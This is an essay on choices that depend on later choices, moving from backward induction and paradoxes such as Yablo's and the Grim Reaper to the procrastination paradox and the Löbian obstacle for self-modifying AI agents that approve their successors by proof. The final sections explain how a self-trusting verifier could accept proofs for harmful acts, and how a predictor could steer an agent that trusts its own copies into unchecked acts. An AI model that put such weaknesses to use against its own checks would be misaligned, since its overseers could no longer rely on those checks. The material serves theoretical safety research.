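# Decisions that depend on later decisions without end, and whether an agent can rely on its own future choices

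## How a choice can depend on a later choice

Under many decision rules, what an agent should do now depends on what it will do later. Someone might leave the dishes tonight because they expect to wash them in the morning, or accept a second drink because they expect to refuse a third. Such a rule gives a clear answer if the later choice has one. But the later choice often depends on a still later one, and so on, possibly without end. Logicians know this structure from sentences that refer to other sentences. It also appears in economics, decision theory and the study of agents that rewrite their own programs, usually as a problem about whether an agent can rely on its *later self*, meaning the same agent, or a successor it builds, at a later point of choice.

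The economist George Akerlof was abroad and had to send some clothes to his friend Joseph Stiglitz in the United States. According to The New Yorker, he decided each morning for more than eight months to post them the next morning, until another friend who was shipping things home took the clothes along. In *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), Akerlof concluded that each decision of this kind causes only a small loss, but the losses add up when the decision is repeated.

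Akerlof's reason for waiting on a Monday was that he would post the box on Tuesday. On Tuesday he could use the same reason to wait until Wednesday. If each day's choice depends on the next day's, without end, what should the agent do under the rules?

### A last day

The choice is easy when there is a deadline. Suppose an agent has a parcel to send, and a courier collects parcels on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and then never again. The agent is determined not to miss the last collection. The trip to the courier is a nuisance, so the agent would like to put it off by one day, but it would rather go today than send the parcel two or more days from now. Before Wednesday, the agent therefore waits if it would send the parcel the next day, and otherwise sends it that day.

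The reasoning starts with Wednesday, the day of the last collection. If the box is still at home then, the agent posts it, whatever else is true. On Tuesday the agent can rely on itself to post the box on Wednesday, so it waits. On Monday it sees that if it waits, it will wait again on Tuesday and the box will be delayed by two days, so it posts the box at once. If the last collection were on Thursday, the same reasoning would give the opposite answer for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday.

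| Last collection | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | post | wait | post | |
| Thursday | wait | post | wait | post |

Each entry records what the agent would do if the box were still there, including on days when it will be long gone.

This method is *backward induction*. EconPort's *Backward induction* describes it as finding the last mover's best act, taking that act as given, and stepping back one move at a time to the start. Battigalli (2026), in *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, notes that it yields a single solution in finite games where everyone can see the earlier moves and there are no relevant ties. Ties matter because the rule doesn't pick an act when an agent is indifferent between two. Because each earlier choice depends on a forecast of later ones, the method also needs an assumption about how later selves will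 act. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Backward Induction* assumes it is common knowledge that each player will act rationally at every future move, even at moves that rational play would never reach.

Wednesday's choice in the example is a *base case*, a choice whose rule determines the act without reference to any further choice. A *consistent pattern* assigns an act to every point of choice so that the agent obeys every rule in the chain. When collections end on Wednesday, the only consistent pattern is "post, wait, post".

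The uniqueness result extends beyond parcels. Rabern, Rabern and Macauley (2013), in *Dangerous Reference Graphs and Semantic Paradoxes*, proved that if sentences refer to one another and no path of reference runs in a circle or goes on forever, exactly one assignment of "true" and "false" fits them all. The proof doesn't require the items to be sentences. Beringer (2025), in *Reference patterns of semantic paradoxes and the problem of their graph-theoretic characterization*, restates the subject for networks of units that are each on or off, where a rule for each unit determines its state from the states of others. If "on" means "acts" and "off" means "does not act", the results apply to choices.

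We can work out every choice that depends on no other, then every choice that depends only on those, and continue as far as possible. Each step allows only one answer. If some choice is still open at the end, it must depend on another open choice, because otherwise its rule would already have given an answer. That second choice must depend on a third open choice, and so on. This chain either returns to an earlier choice, forming a circle, or never ends. We have assumed that neither can happen, so no choice remains open.

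This does not require a longest chain. Rabern and colleagues construct a structure whose first member refers to one chain of each finite length, so there is no upper limit on the number of steps, but every path ends.

### No last day

If the courier instead comes every day forever, Wednesday's choice is no longer a base case, and no other choice takes its place. This is an *ungrounded regress*, a chain or circle of choices, each depending on another, that never reaches a base case.

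An endless chain of choices does not by itself show that the rules are faulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* points out that the axioms of arithmetic also generate a regress, since every whole number has a successor, and few people have found that worrying. The problem, if there is one, lies in how the rules constrain the choices along the chain, which is easier to see when each choice is a yes or a no. Here x₁ stands for the choice on day 1, x₂ for the choice on day 2 and so on, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

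The rule "do what you will do tomorrow" can be written as xₙ = xₙ₊₁, where xₙ is the agent's choice on day n. An agent can obey this rule every day in two ways, by always acting or by never acting. The rule does not determine which.

The rule "do the opposite of what you will do tomorrow" is xₙ = 1 − xₙ₊₁. It also fits two patterns, acting on the odd days and acting on the even days. The parcel rule has this form, since under it you wait if you would post the box tomorrow and post it today otherwise. As the table above shows, the two patterns arise because each extra day before the deadline flips Monday's answer, no matter how far away the deadline is. In both patterns the box leaves by the second day, so eight months of waiting fits neither. Waiting is right under this rule only if you will post the box tomorrow, and an agent that keeps waiting because it expects to do so is wrong every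 day.

No choice can satisfy a rule to be the opposite of itself, x = 1 − x. Nobody adopts that rule directly, but a circle of two harmless-looking rules, each referring to the other day's choice, can have the same effect. Suppose an agent's rule for Monday is to do the opposite of what it will do on Tuesday, and its rule for Tuesday is to do what it did on Monday. It can easily follow either rule alone, but it can't follow both. Since it still does something on both days, it breaks a rule. When every rule in a circle is either "same" or "opposite", an odd number of opposites leaves no consistent pattern of choices, and an even number leaves two.

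These cases resemble some well-known sentences. The *liar* says that it is false, and the *truth-teller* says that it is true. Yablo (2015), in *Knights, Knaves, Truth, Truthfulness, Grounding, Tethering, Aboutness, and Paradox*, notes that the liar cannot consistently be either true or false, while the truth-teller can consistently be either. So the liar matches x = 1 − x, and the truth-teller matches a choice that must equal itself. Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, discusses alongside the truth-teller an infinite sequence of sentences in which each one says that the next is true. This sequence has the same structure as "do what you will do tomorrow", with truth in place of action.

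Kripke argued that such sentences are *ungrounded*. To find out whether a sentence about the truth of other sentences is true, we check those sentences, and if they also mention truth, we check the sentences they refer to. The original sentence is grounded if this search ends in sentences that do not mention truth, and ungrounded otherwise. The logician Hans Herzberger, whom Rabern and colleagues quote, had earlier compared ungroundedness to a bureaucracy where "each clerk endlessly refers you to the next clerk".

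Kripke also stressed that one usually cannot tell from a statement's wording whether it is paradoxical. Suppose Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. This ordinary remark becomes paradoxical only if Nixon's other assertions happen to split evenly between true and false and his one remaining assertion is that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Rules for choice carry the same risk. "Do what you will do tomorrow" is harmless for a shopkeeper whose lease ends on Friday and who already knows what she will do that day, but the same rule gives no guidance to a shopkeeper with no last day.

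Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, holds that the truth-teller is as faulty as the liar. It produces no contradiction, but anyone who tries to work out its truth value enters an endless loop. He explicitly draws the parallel with choice. When a rule allows two patterns of choice, his verdict seems right about the rule, which gives no reason for either pattern, but a little harsh about the agent. An agent with two patterns, unlike an agent with none, can follow one out of habit or because of a promise, and so obey every rule it has.

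An endless chain can still settle every choice. Rabern and colleagues proved that every ungrounded structure allows some set of rules that fits several patterns, but other rules on the same structure may fit only one. For example, the rule "If you will act tomorrow, rest today; if you will rest tomorrow, rest today" refers to the next day forever, but the only pattern that fits it is resting every day.

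### When at least one pattern must exist

Both of the endless chains above had two consistent patterns, and only the circles had none. In general, at least one consistent pattern exists if there are no circles and each rule depends on only finitely many later choices. Rabern and colleagues derived this from a standard theorem of logic. *Structural Fixed-Point Theorems* (Rabern and Rabern, 2021) gives a shorter proof, using patterns that come closer and closer to obeying every rule. When the choices can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a version of the argument needs no technical background.

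The rules in any finite batch may depend on choices outside it, which we can fix arbitrarily. At least one choice inside the batch depends on no other choice in the batch. Otherwise, we could keep following the dependencies from choice to choice within the batch, and because the batch is finite, we would eventually return to a choice we had already visited, which would be a circle. We can work out the choice that depends on no others in the batch from its rule. Some other choice now depends only on choices that are already fixed, so we can work that one out too, and continue back through the batch. This is backward induction, with the arbitrarily fixed choices serving as an invented last day.

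So for every n there is a pattern, Pₙ, that obeys rules 1 to n but may break later ones. We can use these to build one pattern, Q, that obeys every rule. There are infinitely many Pₙ and only two possible answers for choice 1, so infinitely many of them agree about choice 1. Give Q that answer and discard the patterns that disagree. Infinitely many of the remaining patterns agree about choice 2. Give Q that answer, discard again, and repeat for each later choice. After every step, infinitely many of the Pₙ match Q on all the choices settled so far.

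It remains to check that Q obeys every rule. Take any rule m. It depends on finitely many choices, so we can pick a number k that is at least m and at least the number of each of those choices. Infinitely many of the Pₙ match Q on choices 1 to k, so at least one of them has n ≥ m and therefore obeys rule m. Q matches that pattern on every choice involved in rule m, so Q obeys rule m too.

Logicians call this step from every finite part to the whole *compactness*. It guarantees at least one pattern but does not limit how many there are. For instance, the rule "Act, unless you will act on both of the next two days" allows three patterns. Each repeats the cycle "act, act, rest" but starts at a different point in it.

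The last step of the proof uses finiteness to find the number k. A rule that depends on infinitely many later choices has no such k, and with such rules an endless chain can lack any consistent pattern even if it contains no circle, as Yablo's paradox shows. According to Rabern and colleagues, a structure without circles can lack a consistent pattern only if it contains infinitely many members that each refer to infinitely many others. If a thousand rules depend on the whole future and the rest depend only on the next century, at least one consistent pattern still exists. Beringer likewise holds that finite paradoxes need a circle and that paradoxes without one come from a failure of compactness.

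### Proof, trust and Löb's theorem

An agent can know that a consistent pattern exists without knowing which one its later self will follow. One strict answer is to rely on a later act only when there is a proof about it. Understanding what can be proved here requires a few notions from logic.

A *theory* is a set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check. A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by fixed rules. Because a proof is finite, a whole number can encode it. "Theory T proves statement S" then means that some number encodes a proof of S from T's axioms, which is a claim about numbers. A theory can therefore prove things about what it and other theories prove.

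A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. (This differs from a consistent pattern, which is an assignment of acts.) A theory is *sound* if all its theorems are true of the ordinary whole numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, since a contradiction is never true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. One example is ordinary arithmetic with the added axiom "arithmetic proves a contradiction". Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so adding this axiom causes no contradiction. But the axiom is false, because no number encodes such a proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox* gives another example, a theory with infinitely many axioms that cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers. The theory is consistent by compactness, since any one proof uses only finitely many of the axioms.

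This difference matters to any agent that acts on proofs, because a theory can be consistent and still prove that an unsafe act is safe.

In the technical sense, theory A *trusts* theory B for statements of a given kind if, for each such statement S, A proves "if B proves S, then S is true". Suppose an agent acts only when A proves an act safe, and it is considering building a successor that will act only when B proves an act safe. If A trusts B for statements of the form "this act is safe", the agent can approve the successor's acts in advance, without knowing which acts they will be.

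If an agent's theory trusted itself, the agent could hand over to a later self with exactly the same standards. A theory trusts itself about a statement S if it proves "if S is provable in this theory, then S is true". *Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, severely limits this self-trust, because a theory that proves this conditional for S must already prove S. A theory that trusted itself about every statement would therefore prove "0 = 1" and be inconsistent.

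Löb's theorem can also settle a question about provability when the corresponding question about truth remains open. Replacing "true" with "provable" in the truth-teller gives a statement equivalent to its own provability. The theory then proves that if the statement is provable, it is true, so by Löb's theorem the theory proves the statement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an endless version, in which each statement says that all the later ones are provable. This chain has no base case either, but each statement is again equivalent to its own provability, so the theory proves them all.

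## Alice's chocolates: a rule that can be followed at any moment but not at every moment

Some endless chains of choices have no consistent pattern. *A paradox for supertask decision makers* (Bacon 2011) gives two examples in which an agent can respond rationally to any one choice but not to all of them. A *supertask* is an infinite sequence of acts that someone completes in a finite time.

In the second, simpler example, Alice has to say 1 or 0 at 1/n hours past noon, for every positive whole number n. Her last answer comes at one o'clock, the one before it at half past twelve, the one before that at twenty past, and so on back towards noon. There is no first answer, because infinitely many others come before each one. She earns a chocolate each time she follows the rule of saying 1 if she has never said it before and 0 if she has.

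Alice can easily follow the rule at any given moment, because she remembers what she has said and nothing stops her from saying either number. But suppose she earned every chocolate and said 1 at half past twelve. Then all her earlier answers were 0, including the one at twenty past twelve. Since every answer before that was also 0, she should have said 1 at twenty past, so she missed that chocolate. The same argument works for any other time, so she can never have said 1. But then all her answers before one o'clock were 0, and she missed the chocolate at one o'clock by saying 0 again.

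In fact she misses infinitely many chocolates. If she says 1 finitely often, or never, she says only 0 for some stretch just after noon, and she misses a chocolate with every answer in that stretch. If she says 1 infinitely often, each 1 comes after an earlier 1, and she misses a chocolate each time she says 1.

If Alice started at ten past twelve instead, she would give six answers. She would say 1 the first time and 0 the other five times, and go home with six chocolates.

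### The same proof about sentences

Alice's rule is a paradox about truth turned into a rule for action. *Paradox without Self-Reference* (Yablo 1993) describes an infinite list of sentences, each of which says that all the sentences after it are untrue. Suppose the fifth is true. Then the sixth is untrue, and so is every sentence after the sixth. But the sixth says that every sentence after it is untrue, so it is also true, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction follows for any other sentence, so none of them is true. But then every sentence after the first is untrue, which makes the first true. If we replace "sentence n is true" with "Alice says 1 at 1/n hours past noon", this becomes the proof about the chocolates.

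The list attracted attention because many philosophers had thought that a paradox of this kind has to be circular. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Graham Priest soon objected that the list is circular after all. Writing it in the language of arithmetic requires a single predicate that refers to itself and means roughly "no number greater than x satisfies this predicate". Even if he is right about the sentences, I don't think the objection does much harm to Alice's version, because her rule refers only to her earlier answers and not to itself.

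### A button on an endless calendar

Alice's answers depend on the past. Reversing the puzzle in time gives a case about relying on later selves. An agent faces a button every day forever, starting on day 1, and its rule is to press on a given day exactly when no later self will press. This is a natural rule for a job that has to be done once, at any time. For example, someone who needs to post a parcel eventually but doesn't mind when would keep it today if they would post it on some later day, and otherwise post it today.

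No pattern fits this rule. Suppose the agent presses on day n. Then it doesn't press on any later day. But since there is no press after day n + 1, the rule requires a press on day n + 1. So the agent can't press on any day. But if it never presses, there is no press after day 1, so it should have pressed on day 1.

Like Alice, the agent breaks its rule infinitely often. If it presses infinitely many times, every press breaks the rule, because another one follows. If it presses only finitely many times, it should have pressed on every day after the last press.

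The button rule depends on every later choice, so it falls outside the result that guarantees at least one pattern when each rule depends on only finitely many later choices. The proof of that result fails for the button rule when we take a limit. Let Pₙ be the pattern of pressing only on day n + 1. Pₙ obeys the rules for days 1 to n, because on each of those days a press is still to come. But as n grows, the press moves later, and the Pₙ approach the pattern of never pressing, which breaks the rule every day.

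If there were a last day, the agent would press on that day and no other. If that day were a year later, the agent would press a year later too.

Suppose someone infallible tells the agent every morning what its later selves will do. *The End is Near* (Schmid 2024) describes a case like this with an endless series of Grim Reapers, each of which has its own day to swing its scythe. God truthfully tells each Reaper whether a later one will swing, and each Reaper's instruction is to swing if and only if none will. Any one Reaper can follow this instruction, but they can't all follow it if everything they hear is true.

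So with the button, either some self breaks the rule or some forecast is wrong. If the forecaster announces every morning that a later self will press, obedient selves never press, and every forecast is false. If it announces every morning that no later self will press, they press every day, and every forecast is false again. The forecaster can mix its announcements, but as long as the selves obey, it will be wrong infinitely often. An agent therefore can't count on both perfect foresight and the obedience of all its later selves. (If it acted on proofs about its later selves instead of forecasts, the argument would not carry over directly, because an agent may have no proof either way.)

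### Each choice and all the choices

The other puzzle in Bacon's 2011 paper is a game in which both players have a winning strategy. In one version of such a game, a guesser and a speaker play a round at 1/n hours past noon, for every positive whole number n. In each round, the guesser guesses whether the speaker will say 0 or 1, and the speaker hears the guess before saying either. The guesser wins if only finitely many guesses are wrong, and otherwise the speaker wins. The guesser's winning strategy comes from the axiom of choice, and the speaker's is to say the opposite of each guess.

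The speaker's strategy is to say the opposite of each guess, which makes every guess wrong. The guesser's strategy is to first sort all possible infinite lists of answers into families, putting two lists in the same family if they differ in only finitely many places. The *axiom of choice*, a standard principle of set theory, lets the guesser have one favourite list from each family, even though nobody can state a rule for picking them. At any moment after noon, the speaker has already given all but finitely many of the answers, so the guesser knows which family the complete list will belong to. The guesser then guesses the answer that the family's favourite list has in the current place. The real list differs from the favourite in only finitely many places, so only finitely many guesses are wrong, whatever the speaker does.

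Each player can follow their own strategy in any round, but the two can't both follow theirs in every round, because then every guess would be wrong and only finitely many would be wrong.

Bacon concluded that rationality may require the right response at each point without requiring the right response at every point. A requirement to respond rightly at every point would demand something impossible. This is an uncomfortable result, since requirements usually add up. If I have to feed the cat and I have to lock the door, then I have to do both. But the alternative is to excuse Alice from at least one of her answers, and there is no particular answer that we have any reason to excuse. I think it is better to give up the adding-up principle for infinite collections. (A similar question arises for infinite sequences of deals in which each deal looks worth taking.)

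His other conclusion concerns dispositions, and Bacon (2020) returned to it in *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox* with an example involving a button. Imagine that time has no first day, and that on every day a man can press a button. The first press ever gives him a chocolate, and every later press gives him a painful zap. A display shows which one he would get. He should press if it reads "Chocolate" and leave the button alone if it reads "Zap", but by the same proof as before, he can't follow this rule every day.

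Bacon recounts that in 2011 he thought no rational being could face the whole sequence, but that rational beings were still possible. Someone who never meets the button can still be disposed to choose correctly on any given day. If they faced the button on day n, they would press it if nobody had pressed it before, and otherwise they wouldn't. The proof shows only that nobody can act on this disposition every day.

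The difficulty is that the disposition itself can lead to a contradiction, as Bacon shows by adapting a result of the philosopher Kit Fine. Suppose the man had gone without pressing up to and including some day or other. Would he have pressed by day 0? There are two cases:

- If he had declined on every day before day 0, his disposition would have led him to press on day 0.
- If he had declined up to some earlier day but had pressed by day 0, then of course he would have pressed by day 0.

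Those are the only ways the supposition could be true, so if it is true, he would have pressed by day 0. The same reasoning shows that he would have pressed by day −1, day −2, and every earlier day. But then there was no day up to which he had gone without pressing. The supposition therefore implies its own falsehood, although it seems coherent.

In 2011 Bacon relied on David Lewis's theory of statements about what would have happened, on which the last step of the argument can fail. On this theory, it can be true of each of infinitely many things that it would have happened, but false that all of them would have. He now thinks this blocks the argument too late, because the separate conclusions reached before the last step are already implausible. For example, there is no obvious reason why a man who had held off until some unspecified day would have pressed by day −1,000.

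He instead rejects the step that joins the two cases. His example is a party to which John and Mary might come, hostile exes who each make any party better. If John had come, everyone would have had a good time, because Mary would have stayed away. If Mary had come, everyone would have had a good time too. It doesn't follow that everyone would have had a good time if John or Mary had come, since they might both have come. On this view, the disposition is coherent, because if the man had reached some day without pressing, it is indeterminate what he would have done next, and he might never have pressed at all.

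The party example doesn't involve infinity, so Bacon has a reason to give up the step that is independent of the paradox. He grants that defenders of Lewis's theory can reply to such examples that the context shifts between one statement and the next. Whether or not that reply works, his defence is for agents who don't face the endless sequence. An agent that faces the button every day forever can have the right disposition but will still fail to act on it infinitely often.

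### Does the impossibility need an explanation?

These puzzles are related to one that José Benardete published in 1964. A man sets out to walk a mile from A to B. One god will put up a wall if he gets half a mile, a second god will do so if he gets a quarter of a mile, a third if he gets an eighth, and so on. To get any distance past A, the man would have to pass infinitely many points where a god would have stopped him, so he can't leave A, even though no god has put up a wall to stop him.

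Shackel (2005), in *The Form of the Benardete Dichotomy*, traced all these puzzles to two conditions: a series of times or places has no first member, and something happens at each member exactly when it happens at no member before it. (For the endless calendar, "before" has to mean "later than".) Each condition is consistent on its own, but the argument about Alice's chocolates shows that together they are contradictory. On this diagnosis, the puzzles describe impossible situations, and there is nothing further to explain.

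According to Shackel, these stories look possible because the two conditions are spread over three assumptions, any two of which are consistent, and one of the three is left unstated. In the story of the gods, the unstated assumption is that the man keeps walking unless a wall stops him. Without it, the man stops at A for no reason, which is odd but not contradictory.

Many philosophers find this too quick. They ask what prevents Alice from getting every answer right, since she can say whatever she likes at each moment. Yablo told a similar story about demons who each intend to say yes only if no earlier demon has, and commented, "Logic stops them." Laureano Luna objected that logic isn't a force that could intervene, and asked which demons it stops. Alexander Pruss imagined infinitely many people, all free and independent, who each set the dial on one Grim Reaper. Any of them could choose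 the setting required for the paradox. If they can't all do so, it seems that some strange force must be holding them back.

Pruss prefers *causal finitism*, the view that nothing can have infinitely many causes. Alice's situation would then be impossible, because infinitely many earlier answers would influence each of her answers. The view is attractive because it lets us still hold that free and independent choices can be combined in any way, and attribute the problem to the infinite chain of causes.

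*Benardete Paradoxes, Causal Finitism, and the Unsatisfiable Pair Diagnosis* (Schmid and Malpass, 2024) gives the best answer to the mysterious force. In 1735 Leonhard Euler proved that nobody can cross all seven bridges of Königsberg without crossing one of them twice. Anyone who tries will fail, perhaps by doubling back or by giving up, and no force needs to intervene. Now suppose that seven demons each toss a coin, and each demon whose coin lands heads makes a walker cross its own bridge exactly once. Any single coin could land heads, and the demons can all carry out their rules in 127 of the 128 possible results, but not if all seven coins land heads. Nobody concludes that a force is acting on the coins. I find this convincing, since Pruss's argument about the dials would apply just as well to the coins.

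Causal finitists' second argument relies on copying. Suppose that a single Reaper with the right disposition could exist, and that there could be an infinite past with room for one Reaper in every year. Then it seems a world could have a copy of that Reaper in every year, and so contain the paradox. Since the paradox is impossible, the finitist rejects the infinite past. Koons (2021), in *Grim Reaper Part 4 The Finite Past*, states that the argument requires each Reaper's powers to be intrinsic, meaning that it has them whatever its surroundings. Otherwise the possibility of one Reaper would not show that infinitely many are possible together.

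Schmid and Malpass reply that the copying principle should apply only to arrangements without contradictions. The principle needs restrictions anyway, though this one can look like cheating. An unrestricted principle would imply that a world containing nothing but pointless suffering is possible. Many finitists, who use the argument to support belief in God, can't accept that.

Dana and Schmid (2024) show in *Grim Reaper Paradoxes and Patchwork Principles* that copying can lead to a contradiction without any infinity. They imagine light bulbs that are each on exactly when no bulb to the left is on. In a row, the leftmost bulb is on and the others are off. But if sixteen bulbs form a ring, each touching the next, then every bulb is to the left of itself, and no combination of on and off follows the rule. A ban on infinitely many causes can't exclude a ring of sixteen bulbs, so the problem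 seems to be either the copying or the assumption about intrinsic powers.

The endless calendar creates another problem for finitists. Schmid argues that if copying shows that the past must be finite, it shows equally well that the future must be finite, at least if God can tell each Reaper what later ones will do. Koons has denied that anything can have a disposition that responds to the future. That rules out a Reaper that senses later events directly, but Schmid's Reapers respond to what they have already been told. Finitists who don't believe in an infallible forecaster can reject the story for that reason, but those who believe that God reveals the future will find it harder to reject.

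Causal finitism also has drawbacks. Schmid and Malpass argue that it plausibly leads to a finite past and to time that comes in smallest steps, though Pruss has shown that a finitist can avoid the second result by taking a stand on disputed questions in physics. It doesn't cover every version of the puzzle either, because the contradiction would be the same if the Reapers' acts matched the rule by coincidence, with no causal links between them.

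For these reasons I think Shackel's diagnosis is better, at least for rules of choice, though it leaves Luna's question unanswered. Schmid and Malpass accept this, since logic requires only that something goes wrong somewhere, and many different failures would meet that requirement. An agent with the endless button can therefore be certain that infinitely many of its later selves will break the rule, but it can't work out from the rule which ones.

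## The button that a later self will press

If an agent's rule is to press a button exactly when no later self will press it, the agent can't obey the rule every day. Suppose instead that the agent waits whenever it can *prove* that a later self will press, and otherwise presses. It can follow this rule forever, but if it also trusts the proofs of its later selves, it will never press the button.

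This is the *procrastination paradox*. Yudkowsky (2013) presented the theorem behind it in *The Procrastination Paradox* and credited the theorem to Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. The note was one of seven from a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that worked on the theory of self-modifying AI (MIRI, *7 new technical reports and a new paper*, 2013). The story about the button comes from *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), which compares the agent to a person who is always planning to do a piece of work "later".

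The agent wants the button pressed at some time and doesn't care when. Each day it can press, or it can do nothing and face the same choice the next day with the same program. It reasons as follows:

1. If the agent waits today, tomorrow's self will run the same program in the same situation.
2. Tomorrow's self will either press or wait.
3. If it presses, the agent has what it wants.
4. If it waits, it must have proved that a still later self will press, because its program doesn't let it wait otherwise.
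5. Whatever tomorrow's self has proved is true.
6. So some later self will press, whatever tomorrow's self does.
7. So the agent can wait today.

This reasoning doesn't depend on the date, so tomorrow's self also waits, as does every later self, and nobody ever presses the button.

The mistake must be the assumption that tomorrow's self proves only true things, since the earlier steps just describe the program and the later ones follow. The assumption is false here because tomorrow's self will have proved that a later self presses the button, and none does. Each self still obeys its rule, because the rule requires only a proof that someone will press, and every self has such a proof.

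An agent that presses the button on the first day gets everything it wants, and any person can see this at once. Almost every other pattern of choices also succeeds. Many sensible ways of making decisions break down when an agent can wait as long as it likes, so perhaps it is unreasonable to demand a right answer in a problem with infinitely many days. That objection is more reasonable for Alice and her chocolates, since she loses infinitely many of them under every possible pattern of answers. If the success of pressing on the first day can't be derived in a formal model of reasoning, the model leaves out something that people do when they reason about such cases, and it may give wrong answers in cases where the right one is harder to see.

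Another response is to make the agent care less about later times, so that delay reduces the value of pressing the button and a sufficiently late press is worth almost nothing. But this substantially changes what the agent wants. The agent must then also think that a flourishing civilisation that ends after some very long time is almost as good as one that never ends, which many people would deny.

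### An agent that acts only on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares make the story precise with a *suggester-verifier* agent. It has a fallback, a default act for each thing it might observe, and a suggester, a clever program that looks for a better act. The suggester must supply a proof, in some fixed theory T, that the expected value of its proposed act is at least that of the fallback. The agent checks the proof mechanically and takes the proposed act if the proof is valid. Otherwise it uses the fallback.

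This design is meant to remove the need to trust the suggester. Even if the suggester were a very capable system that its builders don't understand, a bad suggestion would still fail the check. As long as the theorems of T are true, the agent does at least as well as its fallback, which could be as simple as doing nothing.

An act in this model determines both what the agent does in the world and what program it runs afterwards. Leaving the program alone is therefore also a choice of successor. To approve a successor, the agent has to prove that handing over to it is at least as good as the current fallback. The proof has three parts:

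- The value of handing over is the average value of the successor's acts, weighted by how likely it is to make each observation. (The model adds a term for the chance that the successor breaks down or gets damaged.)
- If the successor always used its own fallback, the result would be at least as good as the current fallback.
- The successor's actual acts will be at least as good as its fallback.

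The agent can hope to check the first two by studying the environment and the two fallbacks. The last is harder because it concerns acts the successor hasn't chosen yet. When the successor uses its fallback, there is nothing to prove. When it does anything else, it has a proof in its own theory, T′, that its act is at least as good as the fallback. To conclude that the act really is as good, the agent needs to be able to prove in T that what T′ proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares therefore assume that, for every property φ of numbers, T proves "for every number n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true". There are only finitely many possible observations and acts, so numbers can stand for them.

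With this axiom the agent can approve its successor in advance, which matters if the successor is meant to be smarter than the agent that builds it. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, contrasts this with backward induction, in which the agent must plan for every contingency before choosing its first step.

### How self-trust collapses

The natural choice is for the successor to keep the agent's theory, so that T′ is T. To write down such a theory, one can start with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and use Gödel's technique of self-reference to add axioms stating that whatever the resulting theory proves about numbers is true. But Löb's theorem shows that this theory is inconsistent.

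Löb's theorem has a short proof from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Adding the axiom "S is false" to T gives a larger theory, which proves that T doesn't prove S. But if T doesn't prove S, adding "S is false" to T can't lead to a contradiction. So the larger theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. Since adding "S is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves S.

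An inconsistent theory proves everything, so the verifier would accept some proof for any act at all, however harmful.

Löb's theorem still applies if the agent trusts itself only about the statements it needs, those of the form "this act is at least as good as the fallback". Fallenstein and Soares point out that T would then prove that every act open to the successor is at least as good as its fallback, which makes the fallback the worst possible policy. The agent would have a proof in favour of each alternative before learning anything about any of them.

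In the button problem, the fallback is to press. T can prove how the program works from its code, and the trust axiom states that whatever tomorrow's self proves is true. Together, these turn the agent's informal reasoning into a valid proof in T that waiting is at least as good as pressing. The suggester passes this proof to the verifier, which accepts it, and the agent waits.

### The missing base case

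A natural diagnosis is that the agent's reasoning has an inductive step but no base case. The agent shows that if tomorrow's self is right that the button will be pressed later, then today's self is right too. But the agent never finds a day on which one of its selves presses the button for a reason that doesn't involve a later day.

The values that Fallenstein and Soares assign to the acts show the gap. Pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth as much as whatever the agent does next. If the agent waits again, the equation only sets the value of waiting equal to itself. Both 0 and 1 satisfy that equation, just as the truth-teller can consistently be true or false, but the correct value for an agent that waits forever is 0.

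The agent can't find this error by checking its proof more carefully. The error is in the trust axiom, and the proof is valid in T because that axiom takes the place of the missing base case.

If every chain of successors has to end, the inductive step does no harm to an agent with a sound theory. On a known last day, the agent can't prove that a later self will press, so it presses. An earlier self presses unless it can prove that a later one will, in which case it is right to wait. The chain might end because the universe is finite, or because the first agent built a countdown into its successors. An agent that isn't sure there will be a tomorrow also presses today, because it can't prove that tomorrow's self will exist.

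A finite universe therefore prevents the agent from deferring the button press forever, but it doesn't make full self-trust consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that trusts itself about every statement proves every statement, however many days there are. Even on the last day, an agent using such a theory could find a proof that a later self will press the button. An infinite sequence of days makes this failure easier to see but doesn't cause it.

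A comment on *Vingean Reflection* draws a more general lesson from the missing base case, arguing that for every decision, some particular version of the agent should have done the checking itself instead of relying on another version to do it. In the puzzle the comment responds to, an agent facing a difficult decision sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, choose some act. The agent can prove that its copies take only acts they have proved safe. Doing what the copy did would save time, and the post had listed this as something a good agent should be able to do.

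The commenter replied that an agent with this ability would be dangerously easy to steer. Suppose a reliable predictor tells the agent that it is about to take some act. The agent knows that it takes only safe acts, concludes that this one must be safe, and takes it. The prediction comes true whatever the act was, even though nobody has checked that the act is safe. The post's author accepted the point and added the condition that the copy must have decided on its own, or by imitating another copy in a chain that ends with one that did. This looks like the right repair, because it lets an agent rely on another version of itself only when some version has actually worked out the decision.

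### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the agent and its later selves all use plain ZFC, without any axiom of trust. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that whatever it proves is true. The agent can no longer argue that what tomorrow's self proves is true, so the suggester can't use the earlier proof that waiting is as good as pressing. The agent therefore falls back on pressing the button on the first day.

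The drawback is that the agent can't approve obviously harmless changes to itself. Suppose it wants to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one and keep everything else. The successor would have the same verifier, theory and fallback. But it would sometimes act on proofs in ZFC, and to show in general that such acts are good, the agent would need to prove in ZFC that whatever ZFC proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the *Löbian obstacle*. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and they warn that any cure for the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

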